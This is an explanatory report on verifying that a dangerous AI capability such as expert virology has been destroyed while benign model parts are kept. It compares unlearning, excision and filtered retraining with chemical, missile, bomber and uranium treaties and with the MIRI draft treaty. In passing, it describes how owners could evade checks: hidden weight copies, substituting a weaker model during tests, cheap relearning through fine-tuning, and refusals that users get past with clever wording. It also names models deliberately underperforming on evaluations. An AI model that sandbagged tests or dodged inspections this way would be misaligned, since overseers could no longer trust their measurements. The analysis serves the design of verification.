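# Verifying the destruction of dangerous AI capabilities while reusing benign components

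## What would be destroyed, what would be kept, and what must be checked

Verified destruction of an AI capability is a proposed form of arms control. A state or company that has built an AI system with a dangerous ability would give up that ability, keep the system's general-purpose parts, and let an outside inspector confirm the result. Nobody has yet publicly carried out such an agreement, but there are drafts with a related bargain. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current systems.

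People want to keep the rest because knowledge is often dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and bad ends. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post by the AI developer Anthropic about research with the firm AE Studio, gives the example of virology, which can help one person create a vaccine and another design a deadly pathogen.

Suppose a company has trained a large general model that writes software, translates, summarises contracts, and gives expert help with virology. The company's government joins an agreement that forbids any party to keep the virology capability, which is the hazardous capability in this example. The company wants to keep using all the benign components: the general weights, the ordinary training data, the software and the chips.

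### Weights, training and copies

A model of this kind is a neural network, a program that passes an input through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. Its weights are the learned numbers in that arithmetic, and they determine what the model does. A complete set of weights, with the code to run it, is a copy of the model.

Developers produce a model's weights using data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, divides a model's life into three rough phases. Pretraining creates the model. Developers usually have a language model predict the next piece of text across a very large general collection, and adjust the weights after each batch of predictions. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that shapes the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to decline certain requests. Inference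 is the use of the finished model.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that point. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, so an order that covered only the finished model would leave usable earlier versions on disk.

Some large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each word or word fragment. In the usual design, the router learns its choices during training and no one assigns subjects to blocks, so nothing ensures that knowledge of virology ends up in one block. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with its own method, in which labels on the training data determine which block learns from which text, so that the owner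 can later delete the block for one subject. A module, in this sense, is an identifiable set of weights that the owner can remove while the rest of the model still works.

### What an order could cover

The least selective order would require the company to destroy the whole model, meaning every copy of the weights, including checkpoints. The company would keep its chips, software and ordinary data, and could train a replacement on a dataset that excludes the hazardous virology texts (data filtering). This rule is simple but very expensive, because the company would pay for pretraining twice.

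A narrower order would cover only a virology module. The company would delete that module and keep the rest, a process called excision, and could continue using what remains, called the retained model. If the model has no such module, as is normal today, the company would have to fall back on unlearning, which means changing the weights of the finished model until it loses the chosen knowledge.

An agreement could also cover the data and methods someone could use to rebuild the capability. Hazardous training data is the obvious candidate, but deleting it would not change weights already trained on it, and much of it may be public anyway. Roland and colleagues took their virology texts from Europe PMC, an open repository of life-science papers, so a company that deleted its copy could download another. Training recipes, meaning the code and know-how behind a successful training run, are even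 harder to eliminate because engineers keep part of that know-how in memory. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that controls on algorithms would require controls on personnel.

Specialised hardware is the item most like a weapon. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, notes that chips are physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. An inspector can watch a crushed chip leave the building. But the same chips used to train a model in virology also run the translation service, so hardware is the item whose destruction is easiest to confirm and the one least specific to the hazard.

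### How a capability differs from a missile

A crew can destroy a missile by cutting it in half in front of an inspector, and building another requires a factory. Very little of this applies to an AI capability, which Roland and colleagues informally define as the ability to perform a particular type of task.

Anyone who holds a model can copy it exactly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which fits on a single portable drive. Barnett also points out that developers normally train a frontier model as many instances on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints, so even an honest company may have trouble listing all its copies.

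The capability may also be spread through all the weights. Information in a database can be removed by deleting a row, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no way to find and cleanly delete one contained piece of information from a trained model. Expert virology is harder to remove than a single fact because it draws on chemistry, statistics and general biology that the company is entitled to keep. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

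A model can also relearn what it lost. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a test on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using questions on hazardous biology. After a standard unlearning method, the model answered 26% of them correctly. Fine-tuning it on 60 samples of the material it was supposed to have forgotten raised the score to 63%. With a new defence added, the score after the same fine-tuning was 36%. The defence looks useful, though this is one small model and a mild attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it compared prevented relearning once attackers tried a sufficient range of training settings.

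### Suppression, removal and destruction

People use "deleted" loosely for three different outcomes, and an agreement that mixed them up would be easy to satisfy on paper.

Suppression means that the model no longer displays the ability but still has it. The company might train its model to refuse virology questions, or put a filter in front of it. Roland and colleagues describe such measures as behavioural layers on top of knowledge that remains in the model, and users sometimes get past them with clever wording alone. Unlearning can also amount to suppression. *Probe-Geometry Alignment (2026)* reports a small-scale case in which experimenters edited a model so that it stopped producing a memorised secret. A single step of further training on the secret brought it back. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same mark, so the edit had added no resistance to retraining.

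Removal means that the retained model cannot perform the task, even when a competent person tries to restore the ability. Checking this requires a relearning test, which trains the retained model further and measures how much training it takes for the capability to return. Roland and colleagues trained each of their models on 512 text sequences from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens (words or word fragments), and recorded the best performance. They call this a limited adversary. With much more data or compute, they expect partial recovery even from a model whose developer had filtered the subject out from the start. Removal is therefore always relative to a given level of effort, and a treaty that required it would need to specify that level.

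Bogen and colleagues use the same word more narrowly, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training data. The usual "gold standard" is to retrain from scratch without the data. They argue that even this doesn't guarantee anything about outputs, because models generalise. A developer could remove every picture of Spiderman from the training set and the model might still draw something very like him. By the same reasoning, our company could retrain without any papers on a dangerous virus, and the new model might still infer much of their content from the remaining biology data. This would have to be tested, and the answer probably depends on how strong the general model is.

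Destruction means that no copy remains anywhere, including on drives, in backups and on other people's computers. Examining the retained model cannot establish this, because the company could completely remove the dangerous capability from the version it shows to inspectors and still keep the original in a safe.

### The four claims an inspector must check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* divides the verification of rules on large-scale AI into subgoals, each a claim for the inspector to confirm. The virology case can be divided in the same way.

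1. The declared item is gone. A declared item is whatever the company has listed for destruction, here the original weights or the virology module. The inspector has to know that the deleted file really was the model, since wiping a terabyte of noise looks much the same.
2. No undeclared copy remains, whether in a backup, at a contractor, or in another country.
3. The retained model lacks the hazardous capability. The inspector must test the model that the company actually uses, and a low score must reflect inability rather than refusal or deliberate underperformance.
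4. Nobody can regain the capability cheaply. Reconstitution could happen through retraining, by restoring a copy, or by reattaching a module.

The first claim concerns a known object and is by far the easiest to verify. The others are claims that something does not exist or cannot happen. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it may need large amounts of evidence of several kinds to show that it lacks one. Inspectorates cope by basing their work on declarations, looking separately for omissions and inconsistencies, and accounting for inputs that exist in finite amounts, such as chips.

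Chip accounting is more likely to reveal pretraining than fine-tuning or the running of a hidden copy. A company that wanted to pretrain a new virology model from scratch would need many chips for a long time, and a gap of that size in the accounts might well be noticed. Running a hidden copy takes far fewer chips. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 processors that may go into training a frontier model with the few that can run it afterwards. Fine-tuning on a few dozen samples also takes little compute. One sensible reading of "cheaply" in the fourth claim is therefore "with less compute than a party could hide".

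It also matters how quickly a destroyed capability could be recovered. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit partly based on breakout time, which is roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. If the retained model could recover expert virology in an afternoon, inspectors could not realistically visit often enough to catch it.

Reuse makes the fourth claim harder to establish. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, the models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens of virology text, or 0.25% as much. A party that keeps the general weights keeps the results of nearly all the training, including most of what it would need to teach the model the forbidden subject again. The ratio is only suggestive, because these were small research models and their scores measured text prediction rather than usable help in a laboratory. But keeping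 the general weights is still likely to make relearning easier, since a general model is valuable partly for how readily it learns new subjects.

Barnett thinks the whole enterprise fails on the second claim. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and adds that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. He advises against training catastrophically dangerous models at all, which seems right, since one surviving copy may be enough for disaster. His advice is less decisive for lesser hazards, where a party might accept some remaining chance of cheating, as states did when they joined the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol. The third and fourth claims also keep some value when the second is in doubt, because a thief or customer who obtains only the retained model does not get the virology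 expert, even if the company has hidden a copy elsewhere.

### Checking without exposing secrets

In each of these checks, the inspector examines something that the owner wants to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the information inspectors need to confirm compliance may also reveal a state's capabilities and weaknesses. This problem is acute for weights, because an inspector who took the original model away for examination would have a working copy of what the agreement is meant to destroy. The inspector also has to keep the virology test secret. If the company saw it in advance, it could train its model to fail only those questions, and a reader might learn from them which knowledge matters most for a weapon.

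Three tools from cryptography and chip design address parts of the problem. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that locks in a file's contents without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on secret data and signs a statement of what it ran.

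In the virology case, the company could commit to its retained model on the day of the inspection by publishing a fingerprint of the weights. A trusted execution environment could then load the weights, confirm that they match the fingerprint, put the inspector's secret questions to the model and release only the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar scheme, in which the weights under test must be the same as those in training or deployment. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), checking for this match could expose an attempt to substitute a weaker model during the evaluation.

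The protection is weakest against states, the parties most likely to sign such an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief says that confidential computing, the chip feature behind these environments, already permits some verification but is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. The questions in a secure test may also be poor, and MIRI observes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. These tools, including fingerprints of the retained model, work only on files that the owner presents, so finding undeclared copies requires other methods, such as inspections, chip accounting and whistleblowers.

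## Weapons treaties that destroyed the dangerous part and allowed reuse of the rest

States have made similar agreements about weapons, and inspectors have decades of experience with them. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and lets a state turn a former nerve-agent factory into an ordinary chemical plant. Agreements on missiles, bombers and weapons uranium are looser parallels, but each raises a problem that an AI agreement would also face.

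### Chemical weapons plants

The convention's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In a background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), the OPCW reports that 14 states declared 97 production plants. Thirteen states destroyed 74 plants and five converted the other 23 to peaceful purposes, so at least four states did both.

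States could convert only the plants for reuse. For the weapons themselves, an OPCW (2025) briefing says that states had to turn the chemicals irreversibly into a form unsuitable for weapons and make the munitions unusable. As a tiny exception, states withdrew 2.9 tonnes of the most tightly controlled chemicals for permitted purposes, out of about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category of weapons, according to the OPCW's (2025) report on the year 2024.

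To decide what could stay in a converted plant, the negotiators had to sort its contents. Part I of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines "specialized equipment" under three heads:

- The main production train, which includes the reactors and the equipment that separates or purifies the product. This head also takes in any other equipment that has been in contact with a listed warfare chemical, or would be if the plant ran.
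- Machines that fill weapons with the chemical.
- Anything else that someone specially designed, built or installed for weapons production, judged against prevailing commercial standards. The examples include high-nickel alloys that resist corrosion, special air filters, custom control panels and even dedicated spare parts.

Standard equipment is anything outside those categories that the chemical industry generally uses, such as fire-fighting gear, medical facilities and telephones. The same division applies to buildings.

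Under the contact rule, an ordinary pump counts as specialised once nerve agent has passed through it. The same rule would cover almost all of a neural network, since ordinary pretraining spreads the hazardous material through nearly all the weights. Only a model with labelled modules, like the ones Roland and colleagues trained, has anything like a separate production train. The comparison with commercial standards looks easier to apply to models. An inspector could compare the retained model with an ordinary model of similar size whose developer had filtered out the hazardous texts, and treat any extra skill in virology as a special feature that must be removed.

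### How a plant earned conversion

Part V of the annex, which the OPCW publishes as *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, requires a state to physically destroy a weapons plant unless the other members let it convert the plant. The state must destroy all the equipment and buildings, including the standard ones.

1. The state submits a request that justifies the conversion, lists what it will keep and what it will destroy, and explains how it will prevent a "standby" weapons capability.
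2. Within 90 days, OPCW inspectors visit the plant to check the request, and the organisation's Director-General recommends conditions.
3. The conference of all member states decides, on the recommendation of a smaller Executive Council. If any state objects, the interested states consult for up to 90 days.
4. The state and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement containing the conditions and the verification measures. Conversion cannot begin before this.
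5. At least 180 days before the planned start of work, the state supplies detailed plans, with an inventory and proposed checks for each item on it.

To get approval, the state must destroy all the specialised equipment and eliminate the building features that distinguish the plant from an ordinary one. The converted plant may never make, process or consume chemicals on the convention's first two lists, Schedules 1 and 2. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, but Schedule 2 includes chemicals with legitimate uses, which other factories may handle under inspection. A converted plant therefore operates under tighter limits than other factories. An AI agreement could similarly bar the owner of a retained model from fine-tuning it on biology, even if other developers could still do this with theirs.

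Monitoring continues for at least ten years after the Director-General certifies the conversion. During this period, inspectors may enter at any time, watch any activity, examine any equipment, and take samples from any area to check for banned chemicals and their breakdown products. The state also reports every year on what the plant does. After ten years, the Executive Council decides what monitoring should follow. Monitoring can last a long time. The OPCW inspected two converted plants in Libya in 2024, and India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, lists seven of the 23 converted plants as still under monitoring.

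One rule in Part V comes close to a legal limit on reconstitution. A state could temporarily convert a weapons plant into a plant for destroying weapons, but reactivating it for weapons production had to take at least as long as reactivating a plant that was closed and under maintenance. The rule did not require that a return to production be impossible, only that it be no quicker than in this reference case. An AI agreement could similarly require that teaching virology to the retained model take at least as much compute as teaching it to an agreed reference model that was never trained on the hazardous texts. A relearning test could check this, though only for the training methods the inspector thinks to try.

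### Syria and the limits of a declaration

Inspectors could monitor declared plants closely. They put seals on equipment, chose which inventory items to examine, and could inspect each plant up to four times a year on 48 hours' notice. These measures did not cover plants that the owner failed to declare.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons. An international mission oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed. But the OPCW was never able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete. It also documented many chemical attacks in Syria after 2013 and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

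Inspectors got much better access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) described visits to four declared sites and five suspected ones. Its head said he had no doubt that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead the organisation about the extent of their programme. Of the four claims an inspector must check, the first proved true (the declared items were gone), but the second remained in doubt for more than a decade.

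Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection". The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection. As of October 2025 no state had requested one, not even over Syria. The power may still deter some cheating, but an AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden copies would depend on a procedure that chemical inspectors have only practised in exercises.

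### Missiles without their warheads

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary by the educational website Atomic Archive, reports that the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

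The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, allowed a missile's owner to remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements before the missile reached the elimination site. The owner kept what most people would call the most dangerous part and destroyed the vehicle that carried it. That suited a treaty about delivery systems. It also meant that inspectors never had to see a warhead, so the parties didn't need the information barriers that researchers later designed for warhead inspections. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would achieve very little, because it would destroy the software for using a virology model but let the company keep the model's weights.

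Just before destruction began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of items and could look inside the launch canisters. The crew then burned or blew up the stages of a ballistic missile and crushed the emptied front section. They had to cut many of the metal parts at places that were not assembly joints, presumably because a crew could reassemble pieces separated at a joint.

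The rules left some ordinary equipment usable. On the launcher of the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile, the crew removed the mechanism that raised the missile, cut off its mountings and the levelling supports, and sawed at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. The protocol did not require them to scrap the rest of the vehicle, but the chassis of the American Pershing II launcher had to be cut in half.

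A party could also eliminate missiles by launching them. It could not recover data from the flight, apart from unencrypted signals needed for safety, and it could not fit instruments to a stage before burning it. These rules stopped parties from using destruction as a weapons test. The equivalent risk for an AI model is that the company uses it before deletion, for example to write thousands of virology lessons for training a successor. A deletion order that did not address this could fail to eliminate much of the model's knowledge.

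The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a new cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation. Both countries had destroyed their old missiles but kept the engineers and factories to make more.

### Bombers that could be converted back

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed conversion as a cheaper alternative to destruction. If a party converted a bomber so that it could no longer use nuclear arms, or a launch tube so that it could no longer launch a ballistic missile, the item stopped counting towards the cap.

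The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to a non-nuclear role. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, crews removed an interconnection box and the switch that enables the nuclear codes, fitted a plate to prevent a new switch from being installed, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires. The United States also disabled 56 launch tubes for Trident missiles, four on each of its 14 submarines, reportedly by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the tube covers shut.

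Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the results of conversions. The United States replied that New START did not require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking while the treaty was in force. Both positions had some basis in the text, which required each party to be able to confirm the result of a conversion but left room to argue about how hard it had to be to undo. The dispute did not bring down the treaty by itself, but the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* lists it among the concerns Russia had stated by the time President Putin suspended its participation in February 2023.

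New START expired in February 2026. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that 30 of the converted B-52 bombers were still in active service, and that reconverting them would raise the number of active nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. The US Air Force estimated that it could restore nuclear capability to about 30 aircraft for $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each, and an official in the B-52 programme called the work "relatively easy". An American law of December 2024 authorised the Air Force to do it once the treaty lapsed, with a deadline at the end of 2029, but left the choice to the administration.

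Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot whom Scappatura and Tanter quote, called the original conversion "a hedge against future uncertainty". Any party to an AI agreement would be tempted to hedge in the same way. Russia's objection would apply almost word for word to training a model to refuse virology questions, which is much like capping a wire. The model stops answering and an inspector can watch it stop, but the owner can undo the change for a tiny fraction of the cost of the system.

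### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads, after Russia had diluted it for use in power stations. Weapons uranium contains a high proportion of the isotope uranium-235, and most reactors need only a few per cent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 weapons and reports that the final shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. The trade consultancy UxC, in *End of an Era* (2013), gives the total delivered as 14,446 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so each tonne from the warheads became about 29 tonnes of fuel material.

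The deal was designed around reuse, and the product was valuable. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), the diluted uranium met about a third of the need for enrichment services in making fuel for American reactors over the life of the programme. Russia had a buyer for every tonne of weapons uranium it gave up, which is rare in arms control. A company that could keep its general model after destroying the dangerous capability would have a similar reason to cooperate.

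American monitors followed the dilution inside Russian plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which calibrated some of the instruments, describes a portable kit of a radiation detector, an analyser and a laptop. The monitors used it from 1997 and took between 2,500 and 3,000 measurements a year. From 1999, a second system monitored the blending continuously. The NNSA, the American agency in charge, monitored the elimination of 30 tonnes a year. According to *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* (Thomas, 2013), monitoring would also continue in American facilities until the last of the uranium had left them, probably in 2015.

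The NNSA states that diluted uranium can no longer be used for weapons. That is true of the material as it stands, but a country with enrichment plants could enrich it again, with well over half of the work already done. The elimination was permanent because Russia shipped the uranium abroad and reactors burned it. A company that retains a model, by contrast, keeps the equivalent of both the diluted uranium and the means of enriching it.

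The agreement was easier to verify because it covered only the 500 tonnes of weapons uranium that Russia had chosen to sell. It put no limit on the rest of Russia's stock, which everyone knew existed, so nobody had to prove that Russia had no other weapons uranium.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It did not disclose this until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament. The government kept the highly enriched uranium, placed it under international inspection, and later used some of it in a reactor that makes medical isotopes.

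The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, therefore had to confirm destruction it had not witnessed. Its inspectors interviewed staff, visited former weapons sites and studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant. The records let them estimate how much weapons uranium the plant should have produced and compare that with what South Africa presented. The government had destroyed many of the weapons programme's technical documents, which kept the designs from spreading but also removed evidence. The agency was eventually satisfied, partly because the government wanted to be believed and gave it very wide access.

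If a company deleted its virology model before inspectors arrived, they would have a similar job. They could interview engineers and examine training logs and chip records to work out what the company had trained and when. But the IAEA's central calculation compared the amount of material produced with the amount still there, and inspectors couldn't do the same calculation for copies of a file.

### Comparing the cases

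| Case | What had to go | What the owner kept | How hard to reverse | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted chemical plants | Specialised equipment and building features | Standard equipment and buildings | Hard: the state must rebuild the production train | Enter at any time for ten years and take samples |
| INF missiles | Missiles and launch mechanisms | Warhead devices, guidance, some vehicles | Hard for each missile, easier for a state that builds new ones | Count items and watch the destruction |
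| New START bombers | A switch, a box and some wiring | The whole aircraft | Easy: about $150,000 each | Look at the converted aircraft |
| Russian weapons uranium | The high enrichment | The value of the uranium, sold as fuel | Very hard once a reactor has burned it | Measure the uranium and monitor the blending |
| South African weapons | The assembled weapons | The highly enriched uranium | Moderate: the hardest ingredient remained | Examine records and sites afterwards |

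The dangerous part needs to be hard to replace as well as distinct enough to remove. The bombers' nuclear equipment was small and easy to identify, and for the same reasons it was easy to put back. The specialised equipment in a chemical plant was also distinct, but replacing it would have meant rebuilding the core of the factory. A virology module in an AI model could easily turn out to be more like the B-52's switch, since an owner with a hidden copy could reattach it with almost no effort.

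Access helped inspectors only when it gave them informative evidence. Russian inspectors could look at a converted bomber, but they could not tell from looking whether the conversion was reversible. OPCW inspectors could learn more by taking samples in a converted factory, because banned chemicals leave traces that a laboratory can find. For an AI model, the useful access is probably permission to train it, which a relearning test requires.

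All these treaties also depended on physical facts that do not hold for model weights. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and a kilogram that goes into the blending line is no longer in the vault. A missile that has been cut in two cannot also be intact in a hangar. Model weights can be copied, so watching a company delete one copy gives an inspector no evidence about any other. Copying might leave a log entry, but the company controls the log.

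### Baker's more hopeful reading

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker of Stanford University reviewed the same history and reached fairly optimistic conclusions. He studied three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. He found that the strongest verification system in wide use in each group had no known major failure. States made a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, such as developing a banned type of missile, and the systems detected all of them.

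Earlier, weaker IAEA inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite being inspected. This led governments to strengthen the rules, and Baker points out that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA now also receives tips about suspect sites from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites that it lacks.

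For AI, Baker considered rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, with verification mechanisms built into the chips. He answered likely objections by arguing that states had already accepted something comparable. States may fear revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. By his rough calculations, direct inspection costs would be no higher than those states accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

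His optimism depends on two conditions. Someone must first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect AI hardware that also protect secrets. Governments should also set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. He concedes that states are probably less willing to pay for verification in AI than in nuclear weapons, but he thinks this could change as the risks become more pressing.

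His argument gives good reason to think that states could verify limits on large training runs, and therefore that a party would have trouble secretly pretraining a replacement for a model it had destroyed. However, his findings cover only known cases, so they would miss any violation that nobody detected. More seriously, his proposal concerns large training runs, and checks on chips are much less likely to expose a hidden copy of a model or a little fine-tuning. Secret nuclear programmes at least needed uranium, buildings and specialised suppliers, which gave intelligence agencies something to look for.

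## How draft AI agreements define what is forbidden and what may be kept

A missile treaty can define the missiles it covers by their range, and a chemical weapons treaty can list chemicals. An AI agreement could define what it forbids by the computing power used in training, by a list of named models or modules, or by a model's score on a capability test. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 relies mainly on computing power. It contains full treaty language, with definitions, thresholds and procedures.

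### Training compute: the thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft sets limits on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, in a training run. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

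- It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training means further training of a finished model, and includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a state must report the run in advance, with all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

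The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, together cost around $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners of larger clusters would have to keep their chips in declared, monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips. But a fixed compute threshold restricts capabilities less over time, because the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft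 therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets its technical body adjust the thresholds.

The argument for using compute to define what is forbidden is much weaker when the model already exists, because inspectors can test a finished model. Compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned, so a translation model and a model with expert knowledge of virology could have been trained with the same amount.

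Training a model on a narrow hazard such as virology can take an amount of compute far below the thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on the 40 million tokens of virology text that Roland and colleagues used would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the level at which reporting begins. Sixteen H100s would finish in about 25 minutes at the speed the draft assumes. A large model might need more text to become an expert, but its owner could use several hundred times as much without having to report it.

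### What the MIRI draft lets owners keep

The draft lets companies keep running the models they have, including existing versions of ChatGPT, and does not order anyone to destroy existing weights. Its articles on training, chips, research, enforcement and withdrawal restrict what owners may do next. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had released many of these openly, and nobody could realistically stop people from using those. Authorities could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the lower cap on post-training.

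The draft also protects benign development. Its technical body may authorise runs above the normal limit when they are for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations or other activities it considers safe. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general abilities towards ASI.

The MIRI draft treats narrow tools as benign and growth in general ability as the hazard, which is almost the reverse of the division in the virology example. The virology company wants to keep its general model and give up one narrow skill, but under the draft it could keep both.

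Suppose a separate agreement then ordered the company to remove the virology. If the original model had used more than 10^24 FLOP, the company would need special permission to train an equally large replacement on filtered data. It could still use unlearning, which counts as post-training and normally needs far less compute. Excision would be even simpler because it involves no training, only deleting a module, but few models have a suitable module. Together, the two agreements would push most owners towards unlearning, which is the easiest method to undo. Negotiators who want to combine a compute cap with a duty to remove capabilities should therefore exempt filtered retraining from the cap.

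The draft's destruction rules are about hardware. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working chip until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and its "ASI-enabling assets" or make them permanently inoperable. The draft gives chip-making equipment as an example of such assets but never defines them, so a lawyer might argue that the weights of a very capable model qualify, even though the procedures are plainly written for hardware.

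The draft has other gaps concerning weights. A state that discovers an illegal training run must halt and report it, but the draft doesn't specify what happens to the checkpoints already on disk. The governing council's remedies include extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. That list is open-ended, so the council could perhaps order deletion as well. The technical body may also ask for checkpoints and the final model from any monitored run, so inspectors could hold copies of a model that its owner is later ordered to destroy.

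*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a companion version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It has the same thresholds and also does not require destroying existing weights. Its research rules are broader, covering improvements in the efficiency of AI use, and it lacks the paragraph that encourages work on specific applications.

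### A list of named models or modules

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships to be scrapped. An inspector with such a list knows what to look for, and the owner cannot argue that an item falls outside the definition. The MIRI draft applies this approach to chips by requiring each state to submit a register of its large clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days.

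A list of models would need some equivalent of a serial number. A cryptographic commitment to the weights could serve as one, but it identifies only one exact file. If the owner changes a single weight slightly, the commitment no longer matches, although the model behaves almost identically. The list would therefore have to cover derivatives, and somebody would have to decide how different a model must be before it counts as new.

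Scher and Thiergart suggest using a cryptographically secure audit trail that records each change to a model. It could show whether one model was derived from another with only a small number of changes. They note that engineers have yet to secure the whole system of hardware, firmware and software behind such a record. The trail would also miss any changes the owner made to a copy of the model on an unmonitored machine.

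A list also doesn't cover rebuilt capabilities. If the company deletes the named virology module and trains another from the same texts, the new module isn't on the list. A list works best for an agreed event, such as destroying one model on one day, and the agreement needs another definition to govern what the owner does afterwards.

### A score on a test of what the model can do

A test score is the criterion closest to what the parties care about. If the agreement forbids any model that passes a certain virology test, it covers a renamed copy, a modified version and a newly trained replacement.

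However, a score depends partly on the tester. Scher and Thiergart write that an evaluation may fail to bring out a model's full ability because the evaluators lack resources or access, because they don't know the best technique, or because the developer or the model itself underperforms on purpose. Good evaluations may require permission to fine-tune the model or examine its internals. They think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out enough of a sufficiently advanced system's ability.

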